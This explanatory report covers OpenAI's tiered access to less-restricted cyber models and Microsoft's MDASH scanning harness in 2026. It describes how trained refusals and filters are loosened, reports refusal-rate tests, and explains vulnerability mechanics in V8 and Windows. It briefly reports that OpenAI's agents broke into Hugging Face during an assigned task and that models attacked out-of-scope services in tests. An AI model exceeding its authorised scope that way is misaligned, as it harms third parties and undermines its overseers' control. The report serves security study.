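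The rest is inference, and it depends on the difference between filters outside a model and refusals trained into it. Microsoft controls many of the filters on Azure. It says the OpenAI models it offers there come with guardrails and abuse-detection models that Microsoft developed. It also decides which customers may loosen them. Only customers with a Microsoft account team or in an eligible programme can apply, and some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off abuse monitoring. If Microsoft can loosen these filters for customers, it can probably loosen them for its own security staff.

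Trained refusals, by contrast, are part of the model's weights. If a Microsoft engineer runs GPT-5.4 on Azure with every outside filter switched off and asks it for a working exploit for the booking program's overlong file name, the model may still decline and offer to write the missing length check instead. No Azure setting changes that, so she needs different weights, which GPT-5.4-Cyber provides. The companies did not have to settle whether the licence already entitled Microsoft to those weights, because OpenAI could grant access through TAC.

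OpenAI had its own reason to prefer this route. In April it had warned about permissive models on third-party platforms, and Azure is one, even when the user works for Microsoft. An approved workspace on OpenAI's side would let OpenAI see who was making requests and for what purpose.

That arrangement would carry a risk for Microsoft. Its engineers' prompts could describe unpatched flaws in Windows, and OpenAI does not include zero data retention in TAC by default. Unless Microsoft negotiated an exception, OpenAI could end up storing those prompts, which attackers would want to steal. Microsoft would then be protecting some of its own secrets by helping to protect OpenAI. Neither company has given this as a reason for the exchange, but it would explain why they paired the two promises.

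Microsoft had a similar arrangement with Anthropic that month, and its terms are clearer. Microsoft offered Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, to Azure customers who belonged to Project Glasswing. They used it through Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications. Anthropic set the terms of access and decided who got it. Microsoft supplied the computers and the software around the model but could not admit anyone. This makes it more plausible that OpenAI also controlled access to its model while Microsoft hosted it.

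The shared customers Microsoft promised to help protect probably did not get this access themselves. The June rules restricted TAC to approved internal users and barred them from reselling it or building it into products for others. If OpenAI held Microsoft to the same rules, an Azure customer could benefit only indirectly, for example if Microsoft used the models to find and fix a flaw in software the customer runs.

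### Microsoft's two suppliers

The day before OpenAI's announcement, Microsoft published its own plan for AI in security, *AI-powered defense for an AI-accelerated threat landscape*. The plan names one outside model, Claude Mythos Preview, and does not mention OpenAI. Microsoft wrote that it was also evaluating other models from several providers and that "no single model defines our strategy".

By then Microsoft had tested Mythos Preview on CTI-REALM, its own open-source benchmark. The benchmark measures detection engineering, which means writing rules that pick out signs of an attack from a computer's records. In the booking example, a detection engineer might write a rule that raises an alarm whenever someone uploads a referral letter with a file name longer than 255 characters. Microsoft reported "substantial improvements relative to prior models" but gave no scores in the post.

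This is useful evidence about a skill that few others had tested, but it shows little about the abilities that had made Mythos Preview famous. A model can be good at spotting an overlong file name in a log without being able to find the missing check in the code or turn it into an exploit. Without scores, outsiders also couldn't tell how large the improvement was or compare it with the results of OpenAI's models.

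Microsoft's plans for these models went beyond the evidence it had published. It planned to build models "like Claude Mythos Preview" into its Security Development Lifecycle, the checks its software goes through before release. MSRC would handle any flaw the models found like any other, and fixes would go out on Microsoft's regular "Update Tuesday", or sooner if necessary. Microsoft was also scanning some open-source code and planned to report what it found through coordinated disclosure. MSRC had explained earlier in the month that human developers would still check that the fixes were correct.

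Microsoft applies fixes to its cloud services itself, so customers of those services need not do anything. Customers who run Microsoft's software on their own machines have to install the updates themselves, and some will be slow. Microsoft therefore planned to release detection rules for its Defender security product at the same time as the fixes. The rules would not remove a vulnerability, but they would give customers who had not yet installed the fix a chance of noticing an attack that exploited it.

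Microsoft also planned to offer customers an internally developed scanning system that ran on several models, with a preview in June. It had learned from its own tests that finding possible flaws was "only the beginning", because someone then has to confirm which are real, decide which matter most and build the fixes. This is close to Stanislav Fort's argument about the system around the model, and Microsoft had a similar interest in making it, since it sells the system and buys the models from other companies.

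Microsoft still has a good technical reason to use both suppliers. In Vidoc Security's replication that month, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 caught a flaw that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 missed. That was a small test of earlier models, but if models miss different flaws, a company with as much code as Microsoft should want to check it with more than one. A second supplier also protects Microsoft if the first raises its prices or withdraws a model.

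Neither arrangement was exclusive, but the one with OpenAI differed because Microsoft offered help in return. Microsoft's two April posts about Mythos Preview describe testing the model, fixing flaws and coordinating with others in the industry, but they contain no offer to defend Anthropic's systems. The most likely reasons for the difference are Microsoft's large stake in OpenAI and the number of OpenAI's models running on Azure.

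### The commercial relationship that month

The exchange came during a commercial dispute. On Sunday 12 April, Denise Dresser, OpenAI's new chief revenue officer, sent staff a memo about the company's sales. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) reports that she called the Microsoft partnership "foundational to our success" but wrote that it had also "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She wrote that many of them were on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and described demand since OpenAI's recent deal with Amazon as "frankly staggering". Quartz attributes its account of the memo to CNBC, which had viewed it. Microsoft declined to comment to Axios.

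Dresser also accused Anthropic of exploiting fear and of wanting "a small group of elites" to control AI. But two days later OpenAI introduced its own restricted model, and by the end of the following week it had announced restricted access for Microsoft, one of the companies Anthropic had already chosen.

The memo is good evidence of friction over sales. Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in OpenAI, and Microsoft had been describing OpenAI as a competitor since 2024, according to Axios. But the reported passages are about where customers buy OpenAI's products, so they reveal little about how well the two security teams worked together.

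On 27 April, four days after OpenAI's post on X, the companies announced a revised agreement that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. The change largely resolved Dresser's complaint, since OpenAI could now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft remained OpenAI's primary cloud partner, and new products would still come to Azure first unless Microsoft could not, and chose not to, support what they needed. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, and these payments no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress.

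Dresser called the change "a big milestone" in a LinkedIn post quoted in w.media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms on cloud access*. Amazon acted on the change a day later, announcing on 28 April that it would sell OpenAI's models. The head of its cloud business said customers had been requesting them "for a really long time", according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026).

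OpenAI had just introduced a restricted security model and was signing up large companies to use it, and Microsoft was an obvious one to add. This is a simpler explanation for the cybersecurity announcement than a show of friendship before a partial separation, or a concession by one side in the larger negotiation. The companies were presumably already negotiating the new terms on 23 April, but none of the reporting connects the announcement to those talks.

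Microsoft's announcement of the revised agreement mentions cybersecurity only in the closing paragraph, after data centres and chips, as one of the things the companies were still working on together. It is not among the listed terms. If Microsoft's promise to protect OpenAI is legally binding, the obligation must be in another document or in a part of the agreement that the companies did not summarise.

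The new terms affect which customers the promise could cover. A company that buys OpenAI's models through Amazon and uses nothing from Microsoft is not a shared customer, so the more OpenAI sells through other clouds, the smaller the share of its customers Microsoft has promised to help. The restricted models also became available outside Azure. By November, OpenAI's support page listed the names approved customers could use to access both tiers of the programme, by then called Daybreak Access, through Amazon Bedrock. Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI's security was more durable. It still owned a large part of the company and was due a share of its revenue for years, so a serious breach at OpenAI would cost Microsoft money even if it happened on a competitor's computers.

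## May to November 2026: how access to the models works

On 7 May 2026, two weeks after announcing Microsoft's access, OpenAI described the three levels of its programme in detail. It also published a pair of related requests that show the limits of each level.

### The three levels of May

The lowest level was the standard GPT-5.5, available to any customer. The middle level was the same model with TAC, under which the classifier blocked fewer requests from approved defenders. OpenAI recommended this level to most security teams for finding and ranking flaws, analysing malware, writing detection rules and checking patches. The top level was GPT-5.5-Cyber, the variant that OpenAI had trained to refuse fewer requests. OpenAI intended it for red teaming and penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to test its defences. At first, only defenders of critical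 infrastructure could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

Both published requests concern the same flaw in React. The first asked for a working exploit, which ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to provide. With TAC, the same model built a small vulnerable server, wrote an exploit for it, documented the setup and the ways to reduce the risk, and offered to add a patched server for comparison. If the exploit works on the old version and fails on the new one, that is good evidence that the patch works. The engineer at the booking company could test the new length check the same way before sending it to the clinics.

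The second request is to try the exploit on a live website by running a harmless command that prints basic facts about the server. GPT-5.5 with TAC declined, but offered to help the user check whether their own systems were exposed and to draft a test plan that involved no exploit. GPT-5.5-Cyber wrote a program that looks for the vulnerable component on a target, attempts the exploit and saves the output. According to its answer, it had tried the program only on the local test server, where the exploit worked.

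Using the same exploit on a running system instead of a test copy therefore required the top level of access rather than the middle one. The second request doesn't show that the user has permission to test the website, so OpenAI relied on checking the account holder beforehand and monitoring the account. It wrote that its safeguards still blocked attacks on other people's systems, but an approved tester who mistypes the address could get help attacking a stranger's website.

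Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) cited a source familiar with GPT-5.5-Cyber who said its abilities were roughly on par with those of Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI did not intend the preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so the comparison mostly reflects the abilities of the ordinary model.

OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published on 22 June, presented the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber as more capable as well as more permissive. On CyberGym, a public benchmark in which an AI must reproduce known vulnerabilities, the model scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for GPT-5.5. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests long searches for flaws in complex software, it scored 69.8% against 63.1%. Its lead was largest on ExploitGym, where a model must turn a known flaw into a working exploit, with 39.5% against 25.95%. Some of that lead could reflect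 fewer refusals rather than greater skill, because a model that declines a task also fails it.

### What else Daybreak includes

By June, TAC was part of Daybreak, OpenAI's wider programme of models, tools and partners for cyber defence. Daybreak also includes Codex Security, OpenAI's code scanner, which had covered more than 30,000 codebases since March. OpenAI reported that human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 of the scanner's findings as fixed, and that an automatic check, which is harder to trust, had counted over 500,000.

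Another part, Patch the Planet, pays security experts to check AI-generated reports and fixes before they reach the people who maintain open-source software. More than 30 projects signed up, including curl and the programming language Python, and a first five-day sprint produced dozens of accepted patches. The work resembles the open-source work that OpenAI and Microsoft mentioned in April without giving details, but OpenAI named Trail of Bits, HackerOne and Calif as the organisations running it and did not name Microsoft.

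OpenAI also extended TAC to governments. In the month before the June announcement, it set up partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

### Blue, Red and the completion rates

In August OpenAI reorganised the levels into two tiers, which it introduced in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Blue roughly continues GPT-5.5 with TAC, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for security work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading AI models.

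Under Blue, an approved defender could use GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, without the filters around it. Red came with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had built from GPT-5.6 Sol and trained to refuse less and to do better at some specialised tasks. To measure how often the models refused, OpenAI gave them a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack, getting past a login, or gaining more control over a computer than an account should have.

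| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no special access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

On these requests, Blue raised the rate by half a percentage point. Without the outside filters, the model still declined almost everything, so its training mattered far more than the classifier. This supports the guess that Microsoft needed different weights and not just looser filters on Azure, at least for its most aggressive testing. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary defence, because OpenAI chose the kind of requests that Red is for. A Blue customer who wants a code review should see a rate far above 2.0%.

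The measure counts how often a model responds, not how good its answers are, so a model that answered every request with a broken exploit could score 100%. The result also doesn't show how often GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses requests it should refuse, and OpenAI wrote the test itself. A score of 95.0% means fewer refusals for penetration testers, but also for anyone who has stolen a penetration tester's account.

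In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a Mac program that gets past the system's password store and reads the cookies saved by a browser. A thief could use those cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused, as did GPT-5.6 Sol, both with and without Blue. A tester may have a good reason to ask, since a client might want to know what an intruder could take from an employee's laptop.

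### Was the specialised model better at the work?

The results of OpenAI's own skill tests were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also beat GPT-5.6 Sol on an internal test in which the model is given a current open-source project and has to build and write up the most damaging exploit it can. The graders considered how severe the flaw was and whether the model had judged the severity correctly.

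GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on another internal test, in which a model searches a project containing a known flaw and earns points for serious findings, a working proof of concept and a good report. OpenAI thinks this was because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. Detail matters because the maintainer who receives the report has to decide from it whether the flaw is real.

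GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on ExploitBench, where the model must develop a flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, into a full exploit. This is harder than ExploitGym because more of the browser's defences stay on and the model gets less information about the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue did best and used fewer tokens in the standard 300-turn setting, but the gap narrowed with 600 turns. The special training seems to have made the model more willing, and better at some tasks but not all.

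The strongest evidence of GPT-5.6-Cyber's skill came from real software. When OpenAI used it to examine V8 itself, it found two previously unknown flaws that an attacker could combine. The first, CVE-2026-15903, was in the compiler that makes JavaScript run fast. The compiler skipped a safety check when it converted values into whole numbers, so an undefined value could become a very large number. If the program then used that number as a position in a list, the compiler could wrongly treat the position as valid and omit the usual check. A malicious web page could then read or overwrite memory belonging to something else, much as the overlong file name does in the booking program.

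V8 normally confines such damage to a walled-off area of memory. The second flaw offered a way out, but an attacker would still have had to get past Chrome's outer sandbox to take over the computer. OpenAI's researchers checked the findings and reported them to Google, which issued a fix, so they are better evidence than a benchmark OpenAI designed and graded.

OpenAI also reported at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system, three critical ones in a popular database and more than 400 in the kernel, or core, of a popular operating system. It did not name the products, presumably because their makers had not finished fixing the flaws. Outsiders therefore couldn't check the counts or tell whether Microsoft had to fix any of the flaws.

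### GPT-6 Cyber and the tiers in November

On 5 November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of its general model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI emphasises in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that the model stays within the scope researchers set. Models exceeding their scope had become a concern in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face while working on an assigned task.

*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes the test that OpenAI built in response. OpenAI gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with supporting services that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of these services counts as a violation. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI saw no violations by GPT-6 Cyber. This is a large improvement on the kind of violation OpenAI tested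 for, though an unfamiliar network may present opportunities for other kinds.

GPT-6 Cyber also found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most security tasks. Irregular, an outside AI security lab, found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long, multi-step tasks.

TrustList's product listing, *GPT-6-Cyber*, relays ExploitGym scores of 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber and 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. The second score isn't comparable with the higher 39.5% that OpenAI reported for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, because OpenAI had moved to a new version of the test by August. On that version, GPT-5.6-Cyber scored higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber.

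OpenAI at first limited GPT-6 Cyber to a few approved customers, because of concern that in the wrong hands it could supercharge cyberattacks, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*. OpenAI planned to open it to all Red customers over the following weeks. OpenAI's help page still lists a separate approval for it:

| Model | With Blue | With Red |
| --- | --- | --- |
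| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | Existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | All Red organisations |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Separate approval needed |

In May, Blue, the middle level, reduced refusals on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best general model. Blue customers now have to choose between an older model with reduced refusals and a newer one, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, with standard refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue. Until it does, only organisations with Red can make full use of the strongest general models for sensitive security work.

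### From application to a working request

Suppose the researcher who found the flaw in the booking program applies on her own. She must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Before OpenAI checks her identity, she has to turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. She registers two stronger sign-in methods instead. At least one must be a physical security key, a small device that holds a secret nobody can copy. OpenAI checks the key's model when she registers it and currently rejects two specific models.

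The key protects her account from a thief who lures her to a fake sign-in page, since she has no password to type and the key never leaves her desk. It does not protect against an approved user with bad intentions. OpenAI had planned to require keys from 1 September, but existing individual users have until 1 October, according to its troubleshooting page. If she loses every sign-in method and her recovery keys, she may lose the account for good.

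She then verifies her identity, and OpenAI reviews the application. Its support staff can't explain or overturn a failed check. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after correcting a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and asked the holders to apply again. It is unclear whether the issue had let in people who should have failed.

An individual who is approved gets only the Blue tier. In August OpenAI wrote that both tiers were open to approved individuals, but according to its help page, it now reserves Red for approved businesses, with some exceptions that nobody can apply for. In April OpenAI wanted clear, objective criteria and less human discretion, but its current criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which somebody has to judge. Microsoft would do well on that criterion, but a freelancer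 with a good record and no employer might not.

Organisations apply through a separate process, telling OpenAI about their security skills, their planned work and the workspace they will use. According to TrustList, a Red organisation must also use single sign-on, so that staff log in through their employer's own system, and that system must require a second proof of identity.

Approval doesn't change anything until someone turns the access on, and there is more than one switch:

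1. An owner of the organisation's API account enables the tier for a particular project. The person in charge of the project can't do this alone, and the account's default project is not eligible.
2. A programmer uses that project's credentials and, for newer models, names the tier in each request. With some older models, a request that named no tier got the highest one available. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, it gets standard refusals.
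3. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user flips a switch that is off by default.

API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from network addresses that the organisation has registered in advance, so a stolen credential does not work from a thief's own computer.

These switches limit how many people in a large company can reach a permissive model by accident. If OpenAI applies the normal rules to Microsoft, for instance, Microsoft could turn Red on for the staff who attack its test networks and leave everyone else with the standard refusals.

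Approval for either tier still doesn't include zero data retention. In August, *OpenAI Unveils Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models, Previews Privacy-Preserving Safety System* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reported that OpenAI would offer it to eligible API customers for its frontier models, along with a way to detect patterns of misuse without exposing what customers wrote. By November, a project that used GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention had to set up Private Safety Processing, which seems to be that mechanism. If Microsoft was eligible, it could now use OpenAI's models and still keep descriptions of unpatched Windows flaws off OpenAI's servers.

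Approved users still get refusals from both the model and the filters. OpenAI says ambiguous requests are one cause. It asks customers not to include secrets or the names of targets in their complaints, which is sensible but must make some complaints hard to investigate.

Vetting doesn't address the risk that the model might do damage nobody asked for, so in August OpenAI urged customers to take other precautions. It advised them to run security agents in isolated environments away from the open internet, to specify which systems an agent may touch, and to use a review mode that checks risky actions before they happen.

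### Customers, partners and Amazon

OpenAI's June ban on extending TAC to customers or other outsiders still applies to Daybreak.

Suppose the booking company, which uses an OpenAI model to answer patients' questions, also gets Blue so that its engineers can check their code. It must keep the two in separate projects, because if the engineers switched Blue on for the patient service by mistake, people OpenAI hadn't vetted could use a model with fewer safeguards through the chat window.

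Security firms that want to use the models on behalf of customers must join the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI launched on 22 June. A firm applies, builds and tests its service with OpenAI's engineers, and then puts it on the market. The firm can either build the model into a product that shows customers only selected results, or have its own trained staff operate the model and hand over what they find. Either way, customers don't get direct access to the model.

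At launch, partners could use GPT-5.5 with TAC. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) extended their access to Blue or Red, depending on the work. The partners' early statements were cautious. Cisco said it was exploring how to integrate the models, and Akamai, which protects websites, said it looked forward to evaluating ways it could "potentially" use them.

Microsoft is not among the 28 partners whose logos OpenAI displayed in June or the 16 firms it named in August. OpenAI did not present either list as complete, so Microsoft could still be a partner, but it would be an odd name to leave out. The August list includes Microsoft's competitors CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco. On paper, these firms had a way to build OpenAI's restricted models into their products, while Microsoft's publicly known access came through a programme that forbids this.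 Microsoft may have separate terms. If it doesn't, it can use GPT-5.6-Cyber to find flaws in Windows but can't put the model inside Defender.

On Amazon Bedrock, Blue customers get GPT-5.6 Sol and Red customers get GPT-5.6-Cyber. Schock (2026) reports in *OpenAI bringt Cyber-KI Daybreak Red in die AWS GovCloud* that the Red option became available there in August and that OpenAI extended it on 4 November to the part of Amazon's cloud reserved for US government work. OpenAI does not list GPT-6 Cyber for Bedrock, so Amazon's customers were at least one specialised model behind.

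### Which models are the "most capable"?

In June, OpenAI introduced the partner programme as a way to offer "our most capable models with trusted access", a phrase The Decoder had also used for the April promise. The model specified in the announcement was GPT-5.5 with TAC. Partners were not getting the full GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI released the same day and called "our strongest model yet for finding and helping patch software vulnerabilities".

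If OpenAI used the phrase equally loosely in April, Microsoft could have received only the middle level of access. That seems unlikely given Microsoft's stake in OpenAI, but the wording is consistent with it, and OpenAI did not specify Microsoft's level when it described the levels in May, June and August.

The promise would now be worth very little unless it also covers new models as OpenAI releases them. GPT-5.4-Cyber, in April the obvious candidate for the promised access, no longer appears in OpenAI's tables of supported models, and OpenAI plans to remove its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, from the API on 1 February 2027. To use the most capable models under the November rules, Microsoft would need Red, which reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and a further approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

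## May to November 2026: what Microsoft did with AI in its own security work

On 12 May 2026, nineteen days after OpenAI announced Microsoft's access, Microsoft published the first results from the scanning system it had promised customers in April. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* calls the system MDASH, short for multi-model agentic scanning harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools and files, and processes its answers. If the April exchange helped Microsoft find flaws in its own products, the evidence is most likely to appear in MDASH's results.

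### How MDASH works

Several of the people behind MDASH came from Team Atlanta, which won a $29.5 million contest held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with a system that found and patched flaws in open-source software. The team already relied heavily on OpenAI. Its leader, Taesoo Kim, says in Microsoft's interview *From research to reality* that it used more than 100 billion tokens on a single OpenAI model during the contest.

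MDASH uses more than 100 agents, each of them a model with its own instructions and tools. If the makers of the clinics' booking program ran it on their code, it would go through five stages:

1. *Prepare:* MDASH indexes the source code and studies past changes to map where an outsider could attack. The form for uploading referral letters would be on that map.
2. *Scan:* Agents read the exposed code, most of them looking for one kind of mistake. An agent that looks for missing length checks reports the one on file names.
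3. *Validate:* Other agents argue for and against the report. One might object that the web server already rejects long names, so nobody can reach the faulty code.
4. *Remove duplicates:* If three agents reported the same missing check in different words, MDASH merges their reports.
5. *Prove:* An agent creates a file with an overlong name and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the engineers get the file along with the report.

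Kim says the instructions are narrow because a model gets distracted when it has to look for every kind of flaw at once. A general agent still finds more than half of the flaws, though these tend to be shallow.

The agents' arguments imitate those between developers and the people who report problems in their code. Developers often reply that the program is supposed to behave that way, so one agent is told to defend the code as its developer would. Another takes the role of an exploit writer and argues that the problem is worth fixing. The agents then vote, and MDASH spends more effort checking any finding they disagree on.

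Microsoft uses a strong model for most of the reasoning, a smaller and cheaper one for the bulk of the debate, and a second strong one for an independent opinion. A report that survives objections from a model with different weaknesses is more likely to be right. But models trained on similar text can share a mistake, so a crash is better evidence than agreement between models, though not every flaw causes one. Kim says the system still struggles with side channels, where a program leaks secrets through signs such as its timing, and with programs that depart from a formal specification.

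### One Windows flaw, stage by stage

Microsoft described two of its finds in detail. One, CVE-2026-33824, was in the Windows service that negotiates keys for encrypted connections such as VPNs. When a message arrived in pieces, the service reassembled it and copied the record describing it. That record contained the address of a separate block of memory. Copying the record duplicated the address but not the block, so the service later released the same block twice, once for each record.

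It is as if two appointments in the booking program shared one referral letter, and cancelling either appointment deleted the letter. Cancelling both would delete it twice, and the second deletion could damage whatever the program had since stored in the same place. In Windows, an attacker without a password might have used the error to run commands with some of the highest privileges on the machine.

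The mistake involved six files and was not visible in any one of them. The best clue was elsewhere in the same service, where a programmer had made a similar copy and correctly given the new record its own block. Microsoft designed some of its scanning agents to look for this kind of inconsistency, and the index from the prepare stage helps agents compare distant parts of the code.

A finding like this passes the validation stage only if outsiders can reach the code. Here they could, but only on machines set up to accept such connections, like VPN servers. Releasing a block of memory twice is also the sort of error that the prove stage can confirm by running the program.

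Microsoft argues that systems built on a single model miss such flaws, but it doesn't report a side-by-side test. With a much simpler harness, Claude Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, which also depended on several interacting steps. It is plausible that using several models helps, but Microsoft's example doesn't establish this.

### What the May results measured

Microsoft credited MDASH with finding 16 flaws in Windows networking and related services, four of them critical. An attacker could reach most of them over a network without logging in. Microsoft's product teams accepted and fixed the flaws, which were in code that experts had studied for years. This is strong evidence that MDASH finds real flaws, but it doesn't show how many it missed, what the search cost, or how many false reports engineers had to read.

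Microsoft also tested MDASH for false alarms on StorageDrive, a sample driver it uses in job interviews for security researchers. MDASH found all 21 of the driver's deliberate flaws and raised no false alarms. Microsoft has never published the driver, so the models could not have memorised the answers, which makes this a fairer test than most. But it was one run on one sample driver, and interviewers plant flaws that a good candidate can find. Windows is much larger, and nobody has a complete list of its flaws to check results against.

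Microsoft also tested whether MDASH could find flaws in old versions of two Windows components that MSRC, its security response team, had since confirmed. MDASH found 27 of 28 (96%) in the component that manages log files and all seven in the main networking component. Microsoft cautions that these results don't predict how well MDASH will find future flaws.

Another reason for caution is that Microsoft built the specialised agents by studying past flaws and their patches. If those included the 28 cases, the test partly measured how well the agents recognised examples they were built from. Microsoft had also written an add-on for this component that constructs log files to trigger a suspected flaw, and it attributes part of the score to the add-on. That is a legitimate use of expertise, but the agents might do worse on a component without such an add-on.

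The fourth result was 88.45% on CyberGym, or about 1,333 of its 1,507 tasks. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) bases the tasks on flaws that Google's automated testing service had found in 188 open-source projects. At the standard level, the AI gets the unpatched code and a description of the flaw, which usually includes its rough location and cause. It has to write an input that crashes the unpatched version but not the patched one. When the benchmark appeared in June 2025, the best systems solved about 20% of the tasks. According to GeekWire, Claude Mythos Preview was second in May 2026, with 83.1%.

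In the booking example, the standard level is like telling MDASH that the upload form mishandles long file names and asking for a file that proves it. This work is useful because someone has to confirm every report that reaches MSRC, but the hardest part of discovery is already done. The failures support this, since 82% of the cases where MDASH looked in the wrong part of the code had vague descriptions that named no file or function.

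CyberGym is also limited to memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle logic flaws. Every flaw in it was public by April 2025. Wang and colleagues found no strong sign that the models they tested had memorised the answers, but models released in 2026 may have seen more of them.

### Who gets the credit?

Microsoft says it got the CyberGym score with generally available models. That rules out GPT-5.4-Cyber and Claude Mythos Preview, so the score is not evidence for the value of the restricted models OpenAI promised in April. In its conclusion, Microsoft also says that MDASH was helping its engineering teams "using generally available AI models".

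Microsoft could have run the ordinary GPT-5.4 through TAC and still truthfully called the model generally available, but it doesn't mention doing so.

The dates also show that the partnership cannot be credited with finding all 16 flaws. Microsoft presented them all as part of the May update, but according to its own descriptions, it had fixed two of the four critical ones in April, including the one with the shared memory block. The April update came out on the 14th, the day OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber and nine days before OpenAI announced Microsoft's access, so Microsoft must have found those two flaws earlier. Microsoft also told CRN that the April update did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries (*Microsoft Discloses ‘Monstrous’ Number Of Bugs As AI Discoveries Surge*).

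MDASH did use OpenAI's technology, but not in a way that depended on the April exchange. In August, Microsoft said the best MDASH configuration it had before adding a model of its own used GPT-5.4, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3-Codex, which are all ordinary OpenAI models. The models checking each other's work in this configuration therefore came from one company, which weakens the argument from model diversity.

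The Windows team seems to have used a wider mix of models. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026), published on 9 July, describes a debate between "multiple model families" and mentions "leading third-party AI vulnerability discovery models". Those could include GPT-5.5-Cyber, Claude Mythos Preview or both. Microsoft comes no closer than this to crediting a restricted model in its accounts of MDASH, and it attributes no particular flaw to TAC.

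The access may still have been useful. Microsoft may prefer not to say publicly which restricted models it uses, or where. It also sells MDASH to customers, and OpenAI forbids TAC users to pass on their access, so Microsoft is more likely to use the restricted models in its internal work than in the version of MDASH it sells.

OpenAI's restricted models would probably help most with turning crashes into full exploits, a step that MDASH had not automated by July. Kim said that the system stops once it has shown that a flaw exists, usually by crashing the program. His team was working on producing full exploits from those crashes, which would show how much damage a flaw could do and whether a proposed fix really stops an attack. OpenAI trained its restricted models for this kind of work.

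Microsoft could measure the difference fairly easily, because it says that testing a new model against the current ones in MDASH takes a single change of settings. It could run the same Windows code through MDASH with GPT-5.5 and then with GPT-5.5-Cyber, and compare the number of confirmed flaws, the number of working proofs and the cost. This would show much more about the exchange than another CyberGym score.

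### MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and its three scores

On 27 July Microsoft introduced its first in-house security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), it has 137 billion parameters but uses only 5 billion at a time, which makes it cheap to run. Only customers Microsoft has approved can use it, and only inside MDASH.

The new small model does most of the scanning, and GPT-5.4 handles the hardest tasks. Microsoft has described the new model's share in different ways. The model card says it replaced 80% of the models in MDASH, while David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, told Axios that it does roughly 95% of the work (*Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers*). *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) says it handles up to 90% of tasks, at half the cost of the earlier mix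 of OpenAI models.

Microsoft announced a CyberGym score of 95.95% for the combination and compared it with scores of about 83% to 86% for competing models. In August it explained that this was only one of three ways to count:

| Scoring rule | What counts as a success | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any crash | An input crashes the program through any flaw, known or unknown | 95.95% |
| Target | At least one of the inputs triggers the flaw in question | 90.4% |
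| Final submission | The single input the system chooses triggers that flaw | 86.3% |

The first rule is lenient. If MDASH is supposed to prove that the booking program mishandles long file names but instead crashes it with a damaged image, it still scores the point. The crash may be useful, since Wang and colleagues found previously unknown flaws through accidents like this, but it doesn't prove the flaw MDASH was assigned.

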